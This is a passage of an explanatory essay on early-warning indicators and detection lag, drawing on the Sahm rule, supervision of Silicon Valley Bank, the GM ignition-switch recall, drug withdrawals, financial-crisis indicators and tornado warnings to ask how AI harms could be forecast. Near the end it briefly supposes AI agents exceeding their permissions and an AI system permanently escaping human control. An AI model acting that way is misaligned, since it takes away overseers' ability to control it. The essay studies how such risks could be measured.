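The Sahm rule is simpler. It signals a recession when the average unemployment rate over three months is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households, so that help would not have to wait for political debate. The rule would have signalled a recession in the data for February 2008 on today's figures. On the figures available at the time, it would have done so by early June,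 still six months before the NBER announcement.

The rule gave a false alarm in August 2024, after unemployment rose to 4.3% in July. NBER's October 2025 list of recessions showed none after 2020. Sahm had cautioned that unemployment was rising partly because more people were looking for work, which is much less worrying than a rise caused by layoffs. If the payments had been automatic, the government would have sent them unnecessarily. Sahm chose the half-point threshold after seeing how unemployment had behaved in earlier recessions, so its success in those recessions is weaker evidence than its performance since 2019.

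### Harms that no survey asks about

A revision compares two estimates of the same quantity, so it cannot reveal errors in what was measured only once or not at all. The tax records that BLS uses to correct its job count cover employment and wages but not hours worked, so BLS has no annual check on its estimates of hours. The payroll survey also leaves out farm workers and the self-employed, so even an exact job count would not show that they had lost their incomes. Editors of an AI incident database could similarly raise their latest counts to allow for late reports, but not for harms that nobody reports.

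In 2006, many subprime borrowers could keep paying their loans only if house prices rose. Someone had to examine the loans to discover this, because even perfectly accurate figures for jobs and output would not have shown it.

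## Records of regulatory action: banks, cars and medicines

Regulators can look for dangers that no survey covers, because they can inspect a bank's books or take apart a crashed car. When regulators miss a disaster, auditors can often read the regulators' files and find out what they knew and when they acted. The dates in those files help to separate detection lag from later delays. Outsiders can seldom separate the two for a rating agency.

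### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology start-ups and invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Accounting rules let the bank leave losses on most of those bonds out of its capital as long as it planned to hold them until they matured. If depositors wanted their money back sooner, the bank would have to sell bonds at a loss. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew about $42 billion, and California's banking regulator closed SVB the next day.

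Examiners from California and the Federal Reserve had been giving SVB confidential grades from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). These CAMELS ratings included an overall grade and separate grades for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The dates below come from the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

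| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Examiners grade SVB 2 overall and 1 for liquidity |
| Autumn 2021 | A new team proposes a worse liquidity grade; officials put off the ratings for six months to gather more evidence |
| June 2022 | The Federal Reserve's surveillance staff name SVB's parent company as having some of the largest unrealised losses and put it on a watch list |
| August 2022 | Examiners lower the overall grade to 3 and liquidity to 2, but leave market risk at 2 |
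| October 2022 | Examiners propose keeping the market-risk grade at 2 |
| November 2022 | Examiners issue a formal finding that SVB's interest-rate models are unreliable; they propose a market-risk grade of 3, but plan to tell the bank in early 2023 |
| February 2023 | Staff tell the Federal Reserve's governors that SVB's unrealised losses had reached 110% of its capital by the third quarter of 2022 |
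| 10 March 2023 | SVB fails with its market-risk grade still at 2 |

Supervisors had proposed the downgrade about four months before SVB failed, but the concern behind it was much older. The Federal Reserve's own review found that examiners had identified weaknesses in SVB's management of interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. The review called the supervision "too deliberative", because staff kept collecting evidence and looking for consensus. SVB's good ratings from when it was smaller also made it harder for the new team to downgrade it. The review put some of the blame on policy. After a 2018 law relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks, the Federal Reserve had pressed supervisors to reduce the burden on firms, meet a higher standard of proof and give firms due process.

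The inspector general also found missed chances to downgrade SVB, but put more weight on what examiners had not looked at. Between 2018 and 2020 the bank's assets doubled while the hours examiners spent on it fell. Their planning model, designed for much smaller banks, recommended 50 hours a year for liquidity. A large-bank team took over in mid-2021 but did not have all its staff until August 2022. It then concentrated on governance and procedures, and never carried out a full review of interest-rate risk, which it had scheduled for May 2023.

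The two reviews therefore disagree about which kind of delay mattered most. In the Federal Reserve's account, supervisors had recognised enough to act but were slow to do so, and the postponement in autumn 2021 supports this view. The inspector general's account puts much of the delay down to detection lag, since examiners knew that the bank managed the risk badly but had not worked out how much it could lose. The letter they sent with the August 2022 grades supports that explanation. Two months after the surveillance warning, examiners still wrote that SVB's large holdings of cash and bonds offset some of the risk from its rapid growth.

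A newer review has revived the argument. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, called for an independent inquiry in June 2023 and announced its first results in September 2026 (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). Supervisors knew about SVB's main vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed, according to EconoTimes (2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*). Bowman says the results support her plans for new reporting practices (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). Observers had already doubted that the inquiry would be apolitical (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). But the surveillance staff issued their warning in June 2022, nine months before the failure, so the nine-month figure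 does not depend on the new inquiry.

*Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports private conversations in which supervisors said that fear of being wrong often delays downgrades, sometimes for several quarters, even when a bank is clearly in poor condition. Examiners expect the bank's managers, and perhaps their own superiors, to challenge any downgrade that lacks overwhelming evidence. Nobody has counted the cases, but these accounts match what SVB's examiners did in autumn 2021, when they waited even though colleagues had already warned them. Shareholders had no such worry, and SVB's shares fell by almost 30% after it reported its earnings in October 2022. Examiners discussed that fall at the meeting where they decided on a worse grade.

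### How examination ratings go stale

SVB's overall grade of 2 stood for 15 months while the bank kept growing. Cole and Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, studied how quickly such grades lose their value and found a noticeable decline from the second or third quarter after examiners assign them. An earlier version, Cole and Gunther's *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (1995), gives the figures. (The grade for market risk did not exist yet.)

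Cole and Gunther built a statistical model from seven ratios in banks' quarterly accounts, including measures of capital, overdue loans and income. They fitted it to failures between 1986 and early 1988, then used it to rank banks on their accounts for the end of 1987. They also ranked the same banks by their latest examination grades. The table shows how many of the failures in the two years from April 1988 were among the worst 10% of banks in each ranking. Picking 10% of banks at random would have caught 10% of the failures on average.

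| Date of the accounts behind the examination grade | Banks | Failures caught by examination grades | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters of 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters of 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| 1986 or earlier | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Recent examination grades predicted bank failure slightly better than the model, and grades more than a year old did far worse. The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because examiners make banks write down bad loans and the model then uses accounts that include those losses. Examination grades also have purposes other than predicting failure.

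Supervisors' advantage over investors fades in a similar way. Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000), in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, found that supervisors' assessments of large US banking groups were generally worse than share and bond prices at predicting changes in performance, unless the assessment was based on a recent inspection. Supervisors and bond rating agencies also each had information that would have helped the other. Inspectors evidently learn things on site that investors don't know, but that knowledge soon goes out of date.

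More frequent updates might not have saved SVB, because a model based on past failures can miss a new kind of failure even when its data are current. Cole and Gunther's model counts large holdings of securities as a sign of safety, because banks in the 1980s mostly failed over bad loans. It would probably have given SVB a good score for holding the bonds that ruined it. The examiners made much the same mistake in their letter of August 2022.

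Supervisors did better overall than this one failure suggests. Gopalan and Granja (2023), in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, found that supervisors started downgrading banks with large interest-rate risks as early as the second quarter of 2022, but were no more likely to downgrade banks that relied heavily on uninsured deposits. SVB had both problems, which are much more dangerous together than alone. Downgraded banks tended to reduce their holdings of long-term securities afterwards, and the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study suggests that the downgrades may have kept some banks from failing as SVB did.

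*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) likewise found that US supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. However, banks usually fail because supervisors decide to close them, so supervisors are partly predicting their own decisions. A sudden run like SVB's is a harder test of their ability to predict failure.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position, for example when the driver's knee hit the keys. The engine then cut out, and the air bags might not inflate in a crash. By June 2015 the recall covered 8.7 million vehicles, and investigators and claims officials had linked the defect to more than 110 deaths (Scovel, 2015, *NHTSA’s Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects*). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration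 (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, had received its first complaint about stalling in one of these cars in May 2003.

The agency had a system meant to catch such defects early. Under a law passed in 2000, manufacturers must send the agency quarterly counts of complaints and warranty claims, technical reports from the field, and every claim of death or injury. By the end of 2013, GM had submitted about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the cars it later recalled. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) explains why this data produced no warning.

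Many of the reports lacked detail or were filed under the wrong category. Manufacturers sorted problems into 24 categories, although a car may have more than 15,000 parts. GM filed one employee's account of the defect under "engine", another under "electrical", and a service bulletin about it under "steering". Splitting reports this way makes a defect much harder to detect. Suppose a category normally gets 100 reports a quarter, with a standard deviation of 10, and a defect adds 30. The count rises by three standard deviations if all 30 go into one category, but by only one in each if they are spread evenly over three such categories. Because information grows with the square of the shift, an analyst who watches each category separately gets only a ninth as much information per quarter.

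NHTSA's statistical tests could not make up for this. The agency had not worked out what results to expect if there were no defect, so its staff could not tell a real trend from chance. Staff said that running the same test again on the same data gave different results, which managers did not consider a problem. Some reports never reached the tests because GM switched in 2012 to a newer type of Word document that the agency's software could not read. Nobody noticed until after the recall. The auditors found 13 air-bag reports from that period that may have involved the defect, and NHTSA's staff had read only one.

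Consumer complaints were the agency's main source of leads. In 2014 a single employee sorted about 330 a day, deciding on each within seconds and forwarding about one in ten. The agency received 926 complaints about the affected cars between the start of 2013, when screeners had to start recording their reasons, and the recall. The employee forwarded 27 of them, or 3%.

NHTSA did not check whether manufacturers were reporting everything. The head of its defects office told auditors that it relied on an "honor system", and the agency had never used its power to inspect company records for this purpose. One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company admitted it. Another sent no early-warning data for ten years, although the agency had noticed the gap at the start. Staff said that some companies wrote "strange odor" to keep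 a report out of the "fire" category.

A Wisconsin state trooper found the likely cause without statistics. In February 2007 he reported that the switch in a crashed Chevrolet Cobalt seemed to have moved, preventing the air bags from inflating. He had also searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about the same switch. Two employees of the agency's defects office reviewed the file that year, but neither recorded the connection. NHTSA's own crash investigators named the switch as a possible cause that April, but the defects office says its staff did not review that report.

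That November a panel considered a proposal to investigate air-bag failures in the Cobalt and a similar car. The proposal listed four deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes, but the panel declined it without documenting why. An air-bag investigator had argued that complaints were no more frequent than for comparable cars. That comparison is a sensible guard against false alarms, but complaints were a poor measure of this danger. When the office compared 22 models with possible air-bag problems in 2011, the Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints, fourth for deaths and second for injuries. The panel had asked a screener to keep watching the problem, but the screener left in 2008 and the office did not reassign the task.

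NHTSA never identified the defect itself, so the entire delay of almost eleven years was detection lag. The defect was detectable for at least the last seven. A wish to avoid false alarms contributed to the delay. One division chief said the agency could lose credibility with manufacturers if it kept opening investigations that did not end in a recall. About 70% of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 did end in a recall, which is a demanding standard for a step meant to gather evidence. Some screeners responded by not proposing cases they expected their superiors to reject.

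In its defence, NHTSA said that eight screeners, four data analysts and 16 investigators were responsible for 265 million vehicles, and that its investigations had led to 1,889 recalls in ten years. It accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. The auditors did not examine whether GM had told the agency everything it knew. They also knew which defect to look for, so the trooper's report stood out more than it would have in 2007. However, nobody took over the departing screener's task, and hindsight does not explain that lapse.

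### Medicines after the first report of harm

Drug regulators' records cover hundreds of cases. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked up when each drug went on sale, when somebody first reported the harmful reaction in print, and when a regulator or manufacturer first withdrew the drug anywhere in the world.

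| Median interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The middle half of the delays between first report and withdrawal ranged from one to 15 years. For the newer drugs, the middle half ranged from less than one year to eight. These figures understate how long many patients waited, because the delays were measured only until the first country withdrew the drug. Only 43 of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

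Reports of harm have come sooner for more recent drugs, probably because doctors and regulators have become better at spotting reactions. But the time from report to withdrawal has not become consistently shorter for drugs launched since 1960, and drugs with quick first reports did not get quicker decisions afterwards. Earlier reports still helped patients. If doctors report a reaction after four years instead of eight, and the decision takes three years either way, the drug is withdrawn four years earlier. But an earlier report only starts the deliberation earlier, unless the response has been fixed in advance, as it is under some bank-intervention rules.

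One explanation is that early reports come when few people have taken a drug, so regulators must wait for more cases before they can tell whether it is to blame. Regulators may also have come to expect better evidence. Case reports, in which a doctor describes one or a few patients, were the best evidence available for 85% of withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s and 35% of those launched since 2000, though the later group contains only 26 drugs. Stronger studies take longer, which could have offset the time saved by better administration. Onakpoya and colleagues did not test either explanation.

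Part of the apparent progress in reporting may come from how the sample was built. It includes a drug launched in 2000 only if the drug was withdrawn by the end of 2014, so it misses recent drugs whose problems took longer to lead to withdrawal. The same bias should have shortened the time between report and withdrawal, which makes the lack of consistent improvement there more striking. But from 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole sample. Decisions have probably become faster over the long run, though less steadily than reporting has.

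Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, examined 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% came off the market within a year of the first reported death, 15% in the second year and 47% later than that. The first reports of deaths came sooner for newer drugs, but withdrawals did not follow those reports any faster.

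Some of the longest delays reflect a judgement about benefits. Drugs that killed people through overdose stayed on sale for an average of 13 years after the first reported death, compared with four years for drugs that killed at normal doses. The longest delay was 56 years, for the sedative phenobarbital. Sweden withdrew it in 1985, but doctors in many countries still prescribe it for epilepsy. A regulator that keeps such a drug on sale may have recognised the danger long ago and decided that patients were better off with it.

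### The case for waiting

When a regulator bans a product or restricts a bank, it uses state power against a firm that may have done nothing wrong. Requiring officials to produce evidence, and letting the firm respond to it, protects firms from careless or politically motivated decisions. The Federal Reserve blamed these requirements for some of its slow response to the problems at Silicon Valley Bank, but it did not propose removing them.

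Early evidence is also often weak. Onakpoya and colleagues' study of drug deaths cites a follow-up of 63 suspected reactions that doctors had described in medical journals in 1997. Controlled studies supported the suspicion in only three cases. Researchers never looked closely at 52 of the 63, so the other drugs were not necessarily safe. But a regulator who banned a drug after every such report would take many useful treatments away from patients. Strict bank supervision has drawbacks too. In a revised version of their study, Correia and colleagues found that strict supervision during the 2008 financial crisis led to faster closures and saved the deposit insurer money, but could also reduce lending.

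We cannot weigh these harms using studies of withdrawn drugs, because those studies leave out every drug that regulators suspected and then cleared. Suppose that 200 drugs come under suspicion, 20 of them are dangerous, and a regulator takes three years to find out which. A study of withdrawals would include the 20 three-year delays but omit the 180 other drugs, which patients kept because the regulator waited. The audits of SVB and the ignition switch have the same gap, since each began with a known disaster.

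The case for waiting is much stronger for permanent bans than for steps that regulators can reverse. NHTSA could have opened an investigation in 2007 without ordering a recall, and SVB's examiners could have reviewed its interest-rate risk without downgrading it. For medicines, Onakpoya and colleagues suggest temporary suspensions when reports of deaths arrive, and requiring less statistical proof when deciding which deaths to investigate. Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, was temporarily suspended after patients died. It later returned to the market with new safeguards because its benefits appeared to outweigh its risks, but patients who needed it went without it in the meantime.

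## Tests of early-warning indicators on past crises

Examiners judge one bank or product at a time, but since the 1990s economists have also looked for statistics that worsen before a crisis in the whole economy, so that governments can act a year or more ahead. They test these indicators on decades of data from many countries. Because the data include years without a crisis, these tests can count false alarms, which audits of known disasters can't do.

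### The signals approach

The best-known method comes from Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. They defined a currency crisis as a month in which a country's currency falls sharply or its central bank loses a large part of its foreign reserves. For each indicator, such as export growth, they chose a threshold that counts as a signal. The threshold is a percentile of each country's own history, so the worst 10% of months for exports can mean a steeper fall in Mexico than in Thailand. They counted a signal as good if a crisis followed within 24 months and as noise otherwise.

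Suppose a country has 300 months of data and two crises, so 48 of those months fall in the two years before a crisis. Export growth gives a signal in the 30 months when it is lowest.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 12 months | 18 months |
| No signal | 36 months | 234 months |

The indicator gave a signal in 25% of the months before a crisis (12 of 48) and in 7.1% of the calm months (18 of 252). Dividing the second figure by the first gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.29. A ratio of 1 would mean that signals were as common in calm months as before crises, so the indicator would be useless. Researchers try a range of threshold levels and keep the one with the lowest ratio.

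Minimising this ratio favours indicators that rarely give a signal. If a stricter level left only nine good signals and six false ones, the ratio would fall to 0.13, even if all nine came before one crisis and none before the other. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work*, repeated the exercise at the Federal Reserve and searched for the best level between the worst 10% and the worst 20% of months. Most indicators ended up at 10%, the strictest level allowed, so the limits of the search largely determined how often they gave a signal.

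*Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) applied the method to 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises in 25 countries. For currency crises, the best indicator was an unusually strong real exchange rate, which makes a country's goods expensive abroad. Its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.22, and a crisis followed 62% of its signals, compared with 27% of all months. But it gave no signal before 42% of the crises. Real interest rates gave at least one signal before 89% of them, but each signal raised the probability of a crisis by only about five percentage points. Banking crises were harder to predict. The real exchange rate was again the best monthly indicator, and its signals raised the probability of a banking crisis from about 10% to 24%.

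Edison found the same three leading indicators as Kaminsky and colleagues, but could not fully reproduce their other results. In Edison's version, seven of the 14 indicators gave a signal before at least half of the crises, compared with 13 in the original. One possible reason is that Edison obtained the data almost two years later, after it had been revised.

The Asian crisis of 1997 was an early test of the models on events they had not been fitted to. Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, found clear signs of distress up to 18 months before the currencies collapsed. Edison also found signs of vulnerability months ahead, but concluded that the model often missed crises or predicted ones that never came. Both studies appeared after the crisis, when everyone knew which countries to look at. Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) ran a fairer test by tracking several models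 from 1999. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005) report in *Assessing Early Warning Systems* that one model with a long horizon did better than guesswork, agency ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on another was unclear, and two private-sector models with short horizons generally did poorly.

### Credit booms

Researchers have had more success using credit to predict banking crises. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, promotes the credit-to-output gap, which is the ratio of private debt to annual output minus the long-run trend of that ratio. If households and businesses owe 150% of output and the trend is 138%, the gap is 12 percentage points. International banking rules use the gap as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital. The extra capital starts when the gap reaches two points and rises to its maximum at ten.

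Economists often judge such indicators by their receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, so they don't have to choose in advance the level that triggers a warning. For every possible level, the curve plots the share of crises the indicator catches against the share of calm periods in which it gives a false alarm. Quinlan and Pinheiro scored recession indicators by the area under this curve. Guessing scores 50%, and the Chicago Fed's index scored 96%.

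The area under the curve doesn't measure how early a warning comes. Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, therefore also required a signal to come at least a year and a half before a crisis, because banks need time to raise capital, but no more than five years before. The credit gap was the best indicator at longer horizons, and the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, was the best at shorter ones. According to Aldasoro (2018), credit, debt service and property prices were all comparatively high before past crises, and work better as indicators when combined.

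*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) found that fast growth in both debt and asset prices predicted crises much better than fast credit growth alone. The study covered 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and defined a "red zone" in which both had risen unusually fast over three years. For businesses, this meant debt growth in the top fifth of the sample and share price growth in the top third. The household version used household debt and house prices instead. A crisis began within three years in 45% of cases for the business red zone and 37% for the household one, compared with about 7% in normal times.

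They also tested a looser "yellow zone", defined as debt growth in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds. Lead time in this table is measured from when the warning first came on, and only for crises that it caught.

| Warning | Crises it preceded | Warnings followed by a crisis within three years | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 40% | 45% | 2.9 years |
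| Household red zone | 48% | 37% | 3.7 years |
| Either red zone | 64% | 36% | 3.6 years |
| Both red zones | 16% | 79% | 3.0 years |
| Either yellow zone | 82% | 20% | 6.3 years |

These lead times are far longer than those of the credit ratings and bank examinations in earlier sections. But the indicators also miss many crises or raise many false alarms, depending on where the threshold is set. The areas under the curve were between 74% and 77%, well above the 50% expected from guessing but far below the scores of indicators that only have to recognise a recession.

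Some of the apparent false alarms were early warnings. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. Because the test counts only crises that begin within three years of a warning, it marks the warnings of 2002 and 2003 as wrong. An official who took them seriously would have spent several years defending the warning while house prices kept rising.

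### The base-rate problem

Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. In the sample that Greenwood and colleagues used, a crisis began in about 4% of country-years (one country observed for one year). Suppose an indicator gives a warning before 75% of crises and a false alarm in 20% of the years when no crisis is coming. Over 1,000 country-years, it would catch 30 of the 40 crises and give false alarms in 192 of the other 960 years. Only 30 of the 222 alarms, about one in seven, would precede a crisis.

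Coudert (2000) describes this as a basic trade-off for rare events, in which catching more crises means accepting more false alarms. Catching every crisis would barely help in this example, since only 40 of 232 alarms, about one in six, would be right. Cutting false alarms from 20% of calm years to 5% would raise the share of correct alarms to 38%. The business red zone does better than one in seven partly because it occurs in only 6% of country-years. It also counts as correct if a crisis follows within three years, which happens after 12% of all country-years.

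An alarm that is usually wrong may still justify action. In the example, an alarm raises the probability of a crisis from 4% to 13.5%, and no alarm lowers it to 1.3%. By the rule for weighing false alarms against missed crises, acting on the alarm is justified if failing to act before a crisis does more than 6.4 times as much damage as acting unnecessarily. For a warning that is right 45% of the time, the threshold is 1.2 times. Requiring banks to hold somewhat more capital for a few years could easily pass this test, but closing them could not. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that governments should ignore such warnings only if acting on a false alarm does extremely, perhaps implausibly, great damage.

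### The 2008 crisis and tests in real time

Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, asked why some countries suffered more than others. This should have been easier than forecasting, because they already knew when the crisis had happened. They estimated its severity in 107 countries from changes in output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates during 2008, then tested more than sixty possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier. Only the rise in share prices before the crisis was reliably linked to severity. House prices and the quality of regulation were not. Rose and Spiegel concluded that early-warning models were unlikely to predict future crises accurately, since a model would also have to predict the timing.

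The two studies conflict less than they seem. A rise in share prices is half of the business red zone. Rose and Spiegel mostly tested causes one at a time, while Greenwood and colleagues found that credit and asset prices were much more informative together. Rose and Spiegel also left out links between countries, as they acknowledged. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. Taking this into account, Greenwood and colleagues put Germany's probability of a crisis within three years at 37%, and the crisis came in 2008. A country's own statistics may therefore be a poor guide to how badly a foreign crisis will hurt it, even if a worldwide boom is a good reason to expect a crisis.

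But Greenwood and colleagues wrote more than a decade after 2008, and hindsight can make a test look more successful. Researchers may choose indicators because they worked in well-known crises, or set thresholds using later data. When Greenwood and colleagues set each year's thresholds using only data up to that year, the rise in crisis probability shrank from 38 to 34 percentage points in the business red zone and from 30 to 24 in the household red zone. The red zones still predicted crises when they ended the analysis in 2000. Beutel (2018) found that standard statistical models would have predicted the 2007–2008 crisis in many countries without using data from it, but that more complex machine-learning models needed improvement before they could add much.

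Revised data can also make an indicator look more reliable than it was. In *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*, Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) tested models on the figures and forecasts available at the time in eight countries, and warn that tests on revised data can give a false sense of security. Better statistics would not solve the problem for the credit gap. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself, mostly because new data changed the estimated trend. During a boom, nobody can be sure how much of the rise in debt will last. Supporters of the gap can reply that its first calculation only needs to predict crises, even if the trend is later revised. That is a fair answer if the test used the first calculation, but an official who sees the gap shrink after each revision may still hesitate to act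 on it.

### Lakes, climate and flu

Ecologists have looked for warnings that do not depend on knowing the cause of a collapse. A shallow lake can absorb fertiliser for years and then quickly turn from clear to murky. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that many systems show "critical slowing down" as they approach such a tipping point, meaning that they recover more slowly from small disturbances.

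A simple model shows what to look for. Suppose that each week a lake keeps a fraction a of last week's departure from normal, and that random weather adds a disturbance with variance s². The variance of the lake's condition is then

s² / (1 − a²)

When a lake recovers more slowly, more of each disturbance carries over to the next week. If the fraction that carries over, a, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of the lake's condition roughly quadruples, even though the weather has not changed. Each week's condition also becomes more like the last. An observer who sees both changes could warn of a collapse without understanding the lake's chemistry. But the method gives no warning if a sudden shock, such as a chemical spill, makes a healthy lake collapse.

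In 2008 Vasilis Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues reported slowing down in ancient climate records before all eight abrupt shifts they examined. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings objected in 2012 that researchers who study only systems that collapsed will find warning signs too often. They simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point and picked out those that had crashed by chance. Before a chance crash, a population has usually drifted far from normal, and that drift can look like slow recovery. The usual statistics therefore often gave a "warning" when nothing in the system had made a crash more likely. The inquiries into Enron and First Brands also studied companies chosen because they had collapsed.

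Experiments avoid this problem. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to one lake in Wisconsin and left a nearby lake alone. In 2011 they reported warning signs in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. This is better evidence that the signs are real, but an experiment on one lake cannot show how often the same signs would give false alarms elsewhere.

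An indicator that works at first can also stop working. Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate flu levels from searches. Its engineers had tested 50 million search terms and kept the 45 that best matched US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) data on doctors' visits for flu-like illness. The estimates lagged by about a day, compared with one to two weeks for the CDC's figures, and at first the two agreed closely. But Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Google revised it, and the revised version overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

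David Lazer and colleagues, who reported that count in 2014, suggested that Google's changes to its search engine were partly to blame. It had begun to suggest related terms, so people made more health searches without being sicker. They also found that a simple projection from the CDC's earlier figures was more accurate than Flu Trends, and that combining the two was more accurate still. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. Researchers could detect the drift only because the CDC had continued its slower count.

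### What false alarms do to the audience

The calculations so far count the harm from each false alarm separately. False alarms may do more harm if they cause people to stop heeding warnings. Tornado warnings in the United States are well suited to testing for this effect because they are frequent and about three-quarters are false alarms.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. After controlling for other differences, an increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Longer lead times had a benefit of about the same size, so forecasters could not expect to save lives by accepting more false alarms in return for earlier warnings.

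In a 2019 paper, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no such effect in surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's false alarm rate did not predict whether its residents reported taking shelter. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Simmons and Sutter's evidence is more relevant because they counted deaths and injuries, while Lim and colleagues relied on what people said they did. But places with many false alarms may differ in ways Simmons and Sutter could not measure. It is uncertain from these studies how much false alarms weaken the response, though a forecaster would be unwise to assume they do no harm.

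Regulators fear a related kind of false alarm, in which they restrict a product that turns out to be safe. The European Environment Agency's two *Late lessons from early warnings* reports, from 2001 and 2013, collect cases of the opposite mistake. In 1898, for example, a British factory inspector described the harm done by asbestos dust, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. For the 2013 report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called unnecessary regulation. They judged that only four were regulatory false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not settled the question, and some had never led to regulation.

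This is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms. But four out of 88 is not the overall rate of mistaken precautions, because the sample came from critics' complaints and left out most regulations. The count also depends on how Hansen and Tickner treated unsettled cases. A sample that starts from warnings can give a very different result. For example, researchers confirmed few of the suspected drug reactions that doctors described in 1997, though they also studied few of them closely. To learn how often early warnings are right, researchers would have to record warnings when people first make them and follow every one.

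### What a backtest needs

A backtest applies an indicator to past data to see how well it would have worked. It needs many past events, including enough that the indicator's designers did not use. The test by Greenwood and colleagues covered 50 crises, so a measured hit rate of 40% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. With five crises, the uncertainty would be more than 40 points. The evidence is weaker than 50 separate crises would provide, because many of them happened together in 2007 and 2008. Monthly data would not solve this problem, because they would still cover the same 50 crises.

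Economists assembled a sample of 50 crises by combining six decades of data from 42 countries. At a rate of 4% a year, a single country would take 1,250 years to have that many. Some AI harms are common enough for this kind of test. Criminals often use cloned voices for fraud, so a researcher could check whether some indicator rises before reported losses do. But the harms that worry safety researchers most, such as a pandemic started with the help of AI or an AI system that permanently escapes human control, have never happened, so nobody can measure how many of them an indicator would catch. Researchers could still count its false alarms, but that count alone can't show whether the indicator works, because one that never gave a signal would have no false alarms.

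Combining cases would also help less than it does in finance. A few companies develop the most capable models by similar methods and release them worldwide, so ten models that fail for the same reason are closer to one event than to ten. The models also change within months, so a relationship between test scores and harm may not hold from one year to the next, just as the link between searches and flu failed when Google changed its search engine.

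Researchers could test indicators on events that are smaller and more frequent than crises, such as AI agents exceeding their permissions without doing much damage. This works only if small failures have the same causes as large ones. Cole and Gunther's model was fitted to data on banks that had mostly failed because of bad loans, so it would probably have missed the danger at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed for different reasons.

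## AI incident databases and mandatory incident reports

To study small, frequent AI failures, researchers need a record of them. Most public records come from the news, because few laws require anyone to report an AI failure, and governments often keep the reports they receive confidential.

### How cases enter the databases

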